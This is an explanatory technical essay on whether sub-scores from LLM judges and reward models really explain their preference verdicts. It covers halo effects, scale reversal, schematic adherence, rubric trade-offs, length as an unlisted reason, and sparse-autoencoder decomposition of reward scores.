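In a breakdown, a halo makes the effect of one term appear under another. In the first worked example, response A scored 0.6 for clarity and B scored 0.7. Suppose A deserved only 0.4, but its better correctness raised the score to 0.6. Clarity would then contribute −0.03 to A's lead instead of −0.09, and the table would not show that correctness had caused the difference.

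Correlated sub-scores do not prove a halo effect, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. Someone who understands a subject well is likely to write about it correctly and clearly. High correlations, like those between judges' factor scores on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, could therefore come from the responses, the judges, or both.

### Do judges show more halo than trained raters?

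Researchers in educational testing try to separate the two by first estimating how good each essay is overall. Sunkavalli (2026) used this approach in *LLM Judges as Raters* to audit 12 judges, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. The measure of halo is the average correlation between residuals on different criteria.

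The judges first graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, using the exam's five criteria. Their raw scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 on average, depending on the judge. The residuals correlated at only 0.15 to 0.49, so overall quality accounted for much of the raw correlation.

The planned comparison seemed to show more halo in judges than in people. The judges' average was 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained raters, and the difference was just above the threshold of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the trained raters had graded different essays, in English and on different criteria. In a follow-up, judges and people graded the same two sets of English essays on the same criteria, and the result reversed:

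| Essays | Halo among judges | Halo of the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because the follow-up was not part of the original plan and the measure is unstable. The same human raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges, so halo values can't be compared across studies. The method also can't fully separate halo from real correlation. If an essay has unusually good grammar and vocabulary for its overall quality, even a perfect rater will produce correlated residuals.

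### When an overall grade predicts complexity better

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) studied 140 essays, almost all by Asian learners of English. Trained raters had graded each essay overall and on ten aspects. The researchers selected 12 raters who were consistent on every aspect and combined their grades into a reference score for each aspect. They then asked three language models for an overall grade and, in separate calls, for a grade on each aspect. The table shows how closely GPT-4.1's ranking of the essays matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

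| Human reference score | GPT-4.1's grade for that aspect | GPT-4.1's overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| Logicality | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.340 | 0.910 |

GPT-4.1's overall grade therefore predicted the human complexity scores better than its complexity grade did. The complexity grade may just be a worse version of the overall grade, but the similarity among the human scores could also explain the result. The reference scores for these three aspects had correlations of 0.976 to 0.993 with the overall reference score, so anything that predicted the overall score well would also predict them well. The raters had graded each essay overall before grading its aspects, so their overall impression may have influenced the aspect scores (a halo effect).

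Individual human raters' overall grades also correlated more strongly with the complexity reference than their complexity grades did (0.763 compared with 0.737). For Llama 3.1, however, the complexity grade correlated more strongly than the overall grade (0.814 compared with 0.758).

Bannò and colleagues therefore used a second test that removes each essay's overall level. They put all the aspects on a common scale and compared each aspect with the essay's own average. An aspect counted as a relative strength or weakness if it was at least one standard deviation above or below that average. They then measured how well the models identified the same strengths and weaknesses, using a score out of 100 that penalises false alarms more than omissions. Random guessing would score about 12.

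For essays where complexity was a relative strength, GPT-4.1 scored 74 and a single human rater scored 42. GPT-4.1's complexity grade therefore contained information about complexity that an overall grade can't provide, even though it had done worse in the first test. GPT-4.1 scored only 16 on relative weaknesses in willingness to communicate. Averaged over all ten aspects, it scored 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, close to a single rater's 31 and 35. Two raters together did better than any of the models. One judge's sub-scores can evidently vary widely in quality, so a good result for one term is weak evidence that another term is reliable.

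### Separating real correlation from halo

The most direct way to test for a halo is to change one quality of a response and keep the others the same. If an edit makes the facts wrong but leaves the wording equally clear, the correctness score should fall and the clarity score should not move. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 types of edit aimed at particular qualities of a text, had people check the edits' effects, and found that language models did confuse the criteria. The study of overclaiming could not have detected this problem, since its harmless edits changed only the form of a sentence.

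Developers who can't make such edits can measure several qualities, each by several methods. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this design in 1959, and *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) sets out their criteria and applies the design to ergonomic assessments. Two methods should give similar results for the same quality. Those results should also correlate more closely than results for different qualities, even when the different qualities are measured by the same method.

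Suppose that a judge and a panel of people rate the same responses for clarity and correctness, with these correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge's clarity and people's clarity | 0.5 |
| Judge's clarity and judge's correctness | 0.8 |
| People's clarity and people's correctness | 0.4 |

The judge's clarity score correlates more strongly with its own correctness score than with people's clarity scores (0.5). If clear responses were nearly always correct, people's clarity and correctness scores should also correlate strongly, but their correlation is only 0.4. A halo effect in the judge is therefore the more likely explanation. Random errors in the human ratings could lower both the 0.5 and the 0.4, so the comparison needs enough raters to average them out. Ideally, different people would rate clarity and correctness, so that the human scores had no halo effect.

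The design works only if the methods make different mistakes. Two judges may give similar clarity scores because they share the same error, so a second language model is a poor substitute for people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven of its sets of graded criteria. On essays by English learners, for example, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges but 0.18 between judges and human labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

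### Does it help to judge each criterion separately?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents the judge from seeing its other sub-scores, and this seems to reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six low-cost judges grade 125 essays on five criteria, using one call per criterion. The median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

Telling a judge to keep the criteria apart is not enough. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, gave GPT-4o all the criteria in one call and told it to assess each one independently. GPT-4o did worse on every measure than with separate calls. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that longer rubrics give criteria more chances to interfere with one another.

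Even with a short rubric, a judge's scores can differ depending on whether it rates the skills together or separately. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-32B rated responses from 1 to 5 on three fixed skills. When it rated all three in a single call, only 70% of its ratings matched those it gave in separate calls, and all three matched for 41% of responses.

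Sub-scores can show less halo without being more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language-model judges with cheaper classifiers and reached the same conclusions whether the judges saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. GPT-4.1's poor grades for willingness to communicate also came from separate calls. A judge given one criterion per call still reads the whole response, so impressive reasoning could raise the response's clarity score even though the prompt never mentions reasoning.

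### Reversing the rating scale

The numbering of a scale can also affect the scores. Reversing a rubric's numbers, so that 1 is excellent and 5 is poor, doesn't change the description of each level, so the judge should choose the same level. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted scores from the reversed scale back to the usual one, so on a five-point scale s became 6 − s.

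Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when the rubric stays the same, so the researchers also ran the usual version twice. They measured the effect of reversal as

Δ = A_floor − A_flip,

where A_floor is the share of scores that match between the two ordinary runs, and A_flip is the share that match between an ordinary run and the reversed one.

On a set of summaries, reversing the scale reduced agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 4 for GPT-5.4. Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores when nothing changed, and 80.8% matched after the reversal, compared with 86.2% and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Without subtracting, the two models would seem about equally robust, because their agreement after the reversal was so similar.

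Δ was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above the researchers' margin of 0.02 in 30. The largest value was 0.333, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. A check on GPT-4o-mini suggests that the unfamiliar scale didn't simply make judges erratic. Its scores matched 86.6% of the time between two runs with the reversed scale and 90.2% between two runs with the usual one, but only 65.0% across the two scales.

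Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in their average grades, but a judge's harshness does not affect a comparison if it applies equally to both responses. The effect of reversing the scale is less likely to cancel out, because it varies between criteria. On the summaries, reversal affected six of the seven judges most when they rated coherence or relevance, and least when they rated factual consistency with the source. Renumbering the scale could therefore change which term appears to have decided a comparison.

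Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are more robust on criteria they can check against a text, such as consistency. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark even though its requirements were fairly explicit.

Their remedy is to score each response on both scales and average the results. Compared with a single score on the usual scale, this raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings, mostly by about 0.02 or less. On benchmarks for choosing the better of two responses, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 settings. It also doubles the number of calls, so a developer who also judges each criterion separately needs ten calls to grade one response on five terms.

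## Does the overall verdict follow from the sub-scores?

That depends on how the scorer reaches the verdict. In ArmoRM or a weighted rubric, the total is a weighted sum of the sub-scores, so it follows from them by construction. Other judges write the overall verdict themselves. They may rate two responses on correctness, clarity and brevity and then choose A even if the ratings favor B, so researchers have to measure how well the verdict matches the ratings.

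### Predicting a verdict from its sub-scores

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this fit schematic adherence. They measure it by trying to predict the verdict from the sub-scores. For comparison i, let f_ij be the sub-score on criterion j and o_i the overall verdict. The prediction is a weighted sum:

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + ε_i.

The regression picks the coefficients β that make the squared errors ε_i as small as possible. A second version adds the squares of the sub-scores and the products of each pair, in case the judge combines the criteria in a more complicated way. The measure of fit is

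R² = 1 − Σ (o_i − ô_i)² / Σ (o_i − ō)²,

where ô_i is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict. With an R² of 1, the sub-scores predict every verdict exactly. With an R² of 0, they do no better than guessing the average verdict every time. Schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two versions, and the rest is unexplained variance.

Feuer and colleagues applied this measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The researchers asked the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then consider how much each criterion should count for that question, and then give an overall verdict. The judge made all six judgements on the same five-level scale, from "A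 is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to numbers from 1 to 5.

| Judge | R² of the weighted sum | R² with squares and products | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369 to 0.376 | 0.394 to 0.400 | 60.0% to 60.6% |
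| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068 to 0.101 | 0.095 to 0.126 | 87.4% to 90.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's sub-scores predict its verdicts fairly well, but those of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning barely predict its verdicts, even though the judge wrote them just before the verdict. The more flexible regression, which includes interactions between pairs of criteria, helped little with any judge, so those interactions do not explain the gap.

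The sub-scores for most pairs of criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five criteria carry little more information than one. The correlation could come from a halo effect, where a judge's score on one criterion influences its scores on the others, or from answers that really are about equally good on every criterion.

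### Other reasons for a low R²

A judge can base its verdicts entirely on its sub-scores and still get a low R² if it changes the weights from question to question, as the prompt invited these judges to do. Suppose a judge's verdict equals its correctness score on half of the questions and its style score on the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a regression with one set of weights has an R² of only 0.5. More generally, R² in this example is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.93 would raise it to about 0.97, because the choice of score hardly matters when the two nearly always agree. Changing weights could therefore explain most of DeepSeek's unexplained variance only if its sub-scores were much less correlated within individual comparisons than the reported averages suggest.

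Random variation in the judges' ratings could also lower R². *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that response. This noise lowers R² only if it enters between the sub-scores and the verdict, in which case the verdict really does not follow from the breakdown. The judges on Arena-Hard Auto wrote the sub-scores and the verdict in a single answer, and if a second run changes both together, they still fit.

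Ties may also account for some of the unexplained variance. The prompt told judges to choose a tie when in doubt, so a judge that scored A slightly ahead on three criteria could properly call the overall comparison a tie. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a score from the judge's answer. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores, but with 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's in the first two sets of comparisons. These failures are unlikely to be the main cause, because QwQ-32B's failure rate was 5.2% in one set and 0.8% in another, yet without reasoning its unexplained variance was about 60% in both.

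### How a leaderboard hides the problem

Most users of Arena-Hard Auto see only a ranking of models. To produce it, the benchmark turns each verdict into a win or a loss, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results, much as chess federations calculate Elo ratings. When Feuer and colleagues regressed these rankings on the criteria, R² rose to 0.998.

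A model's rating pools its results on hundreds of questions, which can produce this improvement without any change in the judge. If the judge's verdicts differ from its sub-scores in random directions, the differences largely cancel, and models with better average sub-scores still get better ratings. The ranking may be good enough for choosing a model, but the sub-scores still may not explain any given verdict.

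The version with squares and products fitted the rankings perfectly (R² = 1.000), but this may mean little. That version has 21 coefficients, and one of the sets of models has only 12 members, so a regression with one rating per model would fit that set perfectly no matter what the judge had done.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score each criterion separately. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The researchers take the stable ranking as a sign that scoring all the criteria at once did not cause the failures. This is weak evidence, because rankings can look orderly even when individual verdicts don't follow from the sub-scores.

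### Why a high R² would not show causation

The sub-scores could predict every verdict without having produced any of them. A judge might form an overall impression first and then write both the sub-scores and the verdict to match it, and the regression would fit just as well.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether responses met individual criteria and write a short critique either before or after each decision. Another model then checked whether the critique supported the decision. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the decision supported it more often than those written before, even though they could not have influenced it.

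*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of newer judges, collected judgements from 21 language models on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, compared the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A regression on the attribute judgements predicted a judge's overall choices with about 82% accuracy. The judge had not made those attribute judgements as steps towards its overall choice, so they could predict that choice well without having produced it. Cao and colleagues say that the regression's weights describe the judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

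An accuracy of 82% can't be compared directly with an R², so this study doesn't show whether newer judges adhere to their sub-scores better than the four older judges tested on Arena-Hard Auto. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), measured schematic adherence again but used the same four judges. It also ran each judge five times to measure random variation separately.

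### Overlapping sub-scores make the weights unreliable

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) provides better evidence that factor collapse persists in newer models. It tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models that graded university students' work on three dimensions: coverage and accuracy, justification and reasoning, and terminology and clarity. The correlations between dimensions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The paper concludes that the three scores largely capture one underlying quality, although the models presented them as independent assessments.

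This overlap makes regression coefficients an unreliable measure of each criterion's importance. The researchers used the three sub-scores to predict human instructors' grades. DeepSeek's score for terminology and clarity had a negative coefficient (−0.12), as if clearer writing lowered the grade, even though the score on its own rose with the instructors' grades. When scores are this similar, a regression can shift weight from one to another and predict about equally well.

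The variance inflation factor measures how many times larger the variance of a score's estimated coefficient is because that score is correlated with the others. Statisticians commonly start to worry when it reaches 5, and for Qwen's score on coverage and accuracy it was 44.6. A regression may therefore predict verdicts well but still be a poor guide to which criteria mattered.

Some sub-scores overlap less. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the correlations between five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 over 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The paper warns against treating the criteria as independent, but also finds that each contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject the work. This is possible because scores that usually move together can still differ in the cases that decide the outcome.

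Human ratings meant to measure separate qualities can also fail to distinguish them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a large collection of people's comparisons of chatbots, which started with five intended qualities, including task effectiveness and reasoning. The statistical model estimated the correlation between those two at 1.006. No real correlation can exceed 1, so the estimate meant that the data could not separate them. The researchers found that a four-factor model was more stable.

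### The same sub-scores, different winners

Even if a judge respects its sub-scores, they may not determine a winner. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 whose answers didn't depend on the order of the plans found A more insightful. Yet the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall.

Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, with at least 20 such attributes. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They seem to weight the attributes differently. For example, Gemma-4-31B's fitted weights favoured following instructions over correctness, while Gemma-3-27B's favoured empathy over correctness. Individual weights deserve some caution because the attributes overlap, but each judge's set of weights was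 very similar when the researchers estimated it from different halves of the data.

Differing priorities don't fully explain why two judges chose different winners. Such pairs agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons on average, but on only 64.2% of those about factual accuracy, so judges may agree on most of a breakdown but disagree on its most important part.

### When a rubric fixes no winner

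*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about how to get to a campus. Response A mentions walking, which is free, and the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends a single option. The rubric lists four pass-or-fail criteria without weights, and the table shows two weightings it would allow.

| Criterion | Passed by | A − B | First weighting | Second weighting |
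|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to travel | Only A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about cost | Only A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Settles on a single option | Only B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | Only B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weighted difference | | | +0.40 | −0.40 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second, so the same undisputed sub-scores can produce either result.

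To test whether a rubric settles a comparison, Pan and colleagues calculate the whole range of possible differences. Let x_k be the difference between A and B on criterion k, and let W be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The range runs from

min Σ w_k x_k to max Σ w_k x_k, over all weightings w in W.

A wins under every permitted weighting if the whole range is above zero, and B does if it is all below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not establish a winner. This is the case for the weightings between the two in the table, where the range runs from −0.40 to +0.40.

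If a rubric's weights can be any positive numbers, the sub-scores determine the winner only when one response dominates the other, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Neither response dominates in the first worked example, where A was more correct but B was clearer and briefer. B won by 0.05 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but A would have won by 0.09 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the sub-scores explain B's win only together with the weights.

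Equal weights are a common default in rubric grading, but they are still a choice that someone has to make. *Not All Criteria Matter* replaced them with weights based on a language model's comparisons of the criteria's importance, and this improved the accuracy of predicted preferences by up to 5.79%.

A judge that names a winner in such a conflict must have added something to the rubric, even if only the assumption that all criteria count equally. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when the judge doesn't state what it added. The term refers only to what the judge wrote, not to its internal reasoning.

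### TradeoffBench

To find out how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks each answer on five criteria, so the correct sub-scores are known: correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. One answer dominates in 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs of answers, the two are equal in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

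In the main test, the judges did not see the answers. They saw only a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so they could not misjudge the sub-scores. The instructions told them to report a conflict as undetermined, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off where they had it, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. But all six also named winners that the rule did not support:

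| Judge | Unsupported winners in 1,345 conflicts |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% |

Some of these choices depended only on position. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A both before and after the researchers swapped the labels. Across the six judges, 577 choices favoured the same answer in both orders, and all of them went to the answer that was better on more criteria. The instructions had banned this majority rule.

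Judges in ordinary use rarely receive such a strict rule. Pan and colleagues also tried a standard prompt that showed the answers and asked which was better overall. They report results for 849 conflicts that would remain unresolved even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as everything else. The prompt allowed a tie, but the six judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of these conflicts.

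Reasoning almost eliminated the rule violations. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, in several formats and in both orders. They named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements where the criteria conflicted. They also answered every case of dominance and equality correctly, so they weren't calling everything undetermined.

But reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for a total of 400 cases. With the strict rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of these (29.8% of the 400), it gave no premise that would justify the choice, and in 52 of those 119 it returned only the sub-scores and the verdict.

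The 29.8% measures missing explanations, not bad choices. Counting all criteria equally is a natural way to read a rubric without weights, and GPT-6.1-sol chose the answer favoured by more criteria in all 166 cases where there was one. But a reader who sees five sub-scores and a winner can't tell whether the judge counted the criteria or gave one priority.

The tasks were also artificial, and the strict prompt differed in its output format as well as its rule. On realistic responses, GPT-6.1-sol's outputs were more explicit about the reasons. In 29 of the 36 cases where it found a conflict and still chose a winner, its output included a premise.

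### Declaring a range of weights

A developer who needs more decisions does not have to commit to exact weights. Pan and colleagues tested a compromise on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people chose the better chatbot overall and on four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety.

When the weights were assumed only to be positive, the sub-scores settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Where the person had an overall favourite, the result contradicted it only 0.9% of the time. The researchers then required every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's criteria together weigh at least 0.6 and B's weighs at most 0.4, so A wins by at least 0.2. If two favour A, one favours B and one is tied, A's smallest possible lead is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the comparison stays open.

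This settled another 756 comparisons (2.5% of the total), but the result contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of those 756. The results depend on the declared range. If trust and safety could weigh up to 0.55, it could outweigh the other three criteria together, and 238 of the 756 comparisons would no longer be settled.

Trade-offs may matter more often than the high share of easy cases suggests. People's ratings of different qualities overlap, and a halo effect could make one output look at least as good as another on every sub-score when there is a real trade-off between them.

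### Explaining a particular person's preference

The sub-scores in a breakdown often come from someone other than the person whose preference the breakdown is supposed to explain. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In a test that used no language model, they applied the dominance rule to a person's own sub-scores and compared the result with that person's overall choice, then repeated the comparison using the average sub-scores of the other three people.

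They compared the two methods on 2,707 choices for which both gave a winner. The winner differed from the person's overall choice in 16 cases (0.6%) with the person's own sub-scores and in 780 (28.8%) with the other people's averages. Averaging did not cause the difference, because a separate test on 2,175 choices found similar disagreement using the sub-scores of a single other person (29.9%, compared with 0.6% using the person's own).

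A program applied the same rule without error throughout, so only the source of the sub-scores can explain the difference. A breakdown based on other people's ratings can therefore be calculated correctly and still give the wrong reasons for one person's choice. The same risk arises when someone uses sub-scores from a reward model trained on many people's ratings to explain an individual's preference.

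Each person gave both the sub-scores and the overall choice, and may have adjusted one to suit the other, so the 0.6% figure does not show that people chose by consulting their sub-scores. The figure also covers only the decisions where a person's own sub-scores gave a winner, which were 69.5% of those in the test. The remaining, harder cases included conflicts that nobody can explain without knowing how that person weighs the criteria.

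Pan and colleagues tried to infer those weights from up to four earlier conflicts per person. The inferred weights gave predictions for another 110 decisions. The person had an overall favourite in 106 of these, and the prediction was wrong in 16 of those 106 (15%). For two of the 80 people, no weighted sum of sub-scores with fixed positive weights could explain even the few earlier choices.

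## Which reasons have no term, and can they be found inside the reward model?

A preference can depend on a quality that has no term in the breakdown. The breakdown will then either omit that quality or attribute its effect to a term for something that tends to occur with it.

Response length is a likely example of a reason with no term. Suppose a judge favours long answers, and its rubric has a criterion for completeness but none for length. If the total is a sum of the sub-scores, length can affect it only by changing one of them. Longer answers usually cover more points, so most of the effect will probably appear in the completeness score, and the breakdown won't show that a term is missing.

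If the judge writes its own verdict, length can also affect the verdict directly. Let C be a response's completeness and L its length, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the verdict is

V = aC + bL,

a regression that includes only completeness will give it a coefficient of a + bρ. With a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the coefficient is 0.7, and more than half of it comes from length. The regression would still explain about 84% of the variation in the verdicts, so a good fit does not show that the list is complete.

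### Rubric scores and lawyers' preferences

A person's choice may also rest on something that no criterion covers. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this by having lawyers judge the same kind of work both with a rubric and by direct comparison. The 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a client interview, came from a private benchmark compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

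Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work at three levels, following prompts to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, saw one output from each level. For some tasks they scored the three outputs with the rubric, and for others they chose the better output in each pair, giving 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

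| Measure | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled by task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of individual comparisons that favour the better output | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

As with the Arena-Hard Auto rankings, pooling makes a modest but consistent preference look nearly perfect, which enlarges the difference in the first row. A single comparison was right about two thirds of the time, while a pair of rubric scores did little better than chance. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, showing no difference between the levels.

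The lawyers may have recognised qualities that are hard to write down in advance, such as persuasive force. If so, direct comparison should have helped the most experienced lawyers most, but its advantage was 18.7 percentage points among lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience and 5.0 points among those with at least 20. The senior group had only seven lawyers, however. Yang and colleagues also suggest that comparing two texts is easier than scoring one, and that these rubrics may not have matched the six qualities the prompts varied.

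Length may have been one of the missing reasons. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker output with a new one that was longer than the excellent output. The share who preferred the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the two shares are

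0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

where L is now the effect of length on the share and Q is the effect of everything else. This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. Longer legal work may also contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to reach a word count may change more than its length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rubrics left out something the lawyers responded to, but not that it was expertise.

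### How much ground a list of criteria covers

Some rubrics are meant for reuse across many prompts, which makes it harder to anticipate every relevant quality. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compares five existing methods of producing such rubrics with its own. It measures applicability (the average share of a rubric's criteria relevant to a prompt) and effective dimensionality (an estimate of how many independent directions the scores cover).

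To calculate effective dimensionality, a judge scores many responses on all K criteria. The covariance matrix of these scores has K eigenvalues, each of which gives the variance along one of K perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_1 to p_K, and the effective dimensionality is

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If the criteria vary equally and independently, every share is 1/K and D equals K. If they all rise and fall together, one direction has all the variance and D is 1. For two criteria with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so D is about 1.4.

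The table gives the results on UltraFeedback. The last column is how often judges using the rubric agreed with the recorded preferences, averaged over four datasets and three judges.

| Rubric method | Criteria | Applicability | Effective dimensionality | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82% | 3 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75% | 7 | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 4 | 63% | 4 | 67.5% |
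| AutoRule | 25 | 40% | 18 | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 10 | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, as first discovered | 20 | 58% | 15 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 20 | 34% | 11 | 68.6% |

The original PReMISE rubric covered five times as many directions as AgentEval's, but its predictions were less accurate. A language model had built the rubric by listing qualities on which pairs of responses differed, and the preferred response scored higher on some of those qualities only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only the qualities on which the preferred response usually scored higher, accuracy rose to 68.6% and the number of directions fell to 11.

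Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy even though fewer than one of its 20 criteria applied to a typical prompt. The judges must have relied heavily on their own judgment of which response was better, and a breakdown by those criteria would miss most of that judgment. Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, did slightly worse with the selected PReMISE rubric than with no rubric.

Neither measure can detect a missing reason directly. A criterion that a judge scored at random would add a direction without explaining anything, and a rubric with 18 directions could still leave out length.

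### Splitting a score into features

A developer can instead ask a language model to suggest reasons freely and check them by rewriting the responses, as He and colleagues did. Another option is to look inside the reward model for qualities that it computes, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns the activity into feature strengths, most of which are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activity from them. The autoencoder learns the features as it is trained to rebuild the activity accurately using few of them, so nobody has to specify them beforehand.

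Reward models suit this method because their last step is simple. Like each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers, h, that represent the prompt and response inside the model:

r = w · h + b.

Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds h from features with strengths z_i and directions d_i, plus a constant c, and that e is the part it fails to rebuild. Then

h = Σ z_i d_i + c + e,

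and substituting this into the first equation gives

r = Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · e + w · c + b.

Each feature now has a strength, which acts as its sub-score, and a weight, w · d_i. The constants cancel when one subtracts the score of response B from that of response A:

r_A − r_B = Σ (z_i,A − z_i,B)(w · d_i) + w · (e_A − e_B).

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) gives this split for ordinary reward models as an approximation that omits the error term. *IR³* (2026) applies it to a reward reconstructed from a trained policy.

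The error term e reintroduces the missing-term problem. Training makes e small overall, but not specifically in the direction that affects the score. If two responses' scores differ by 0.5 and the errors account for 0.4 of that, the features explain only a fifth of the gap. Anyone with access to the model can calculate the size of this missing part, unlike that of an unlisted criterion.

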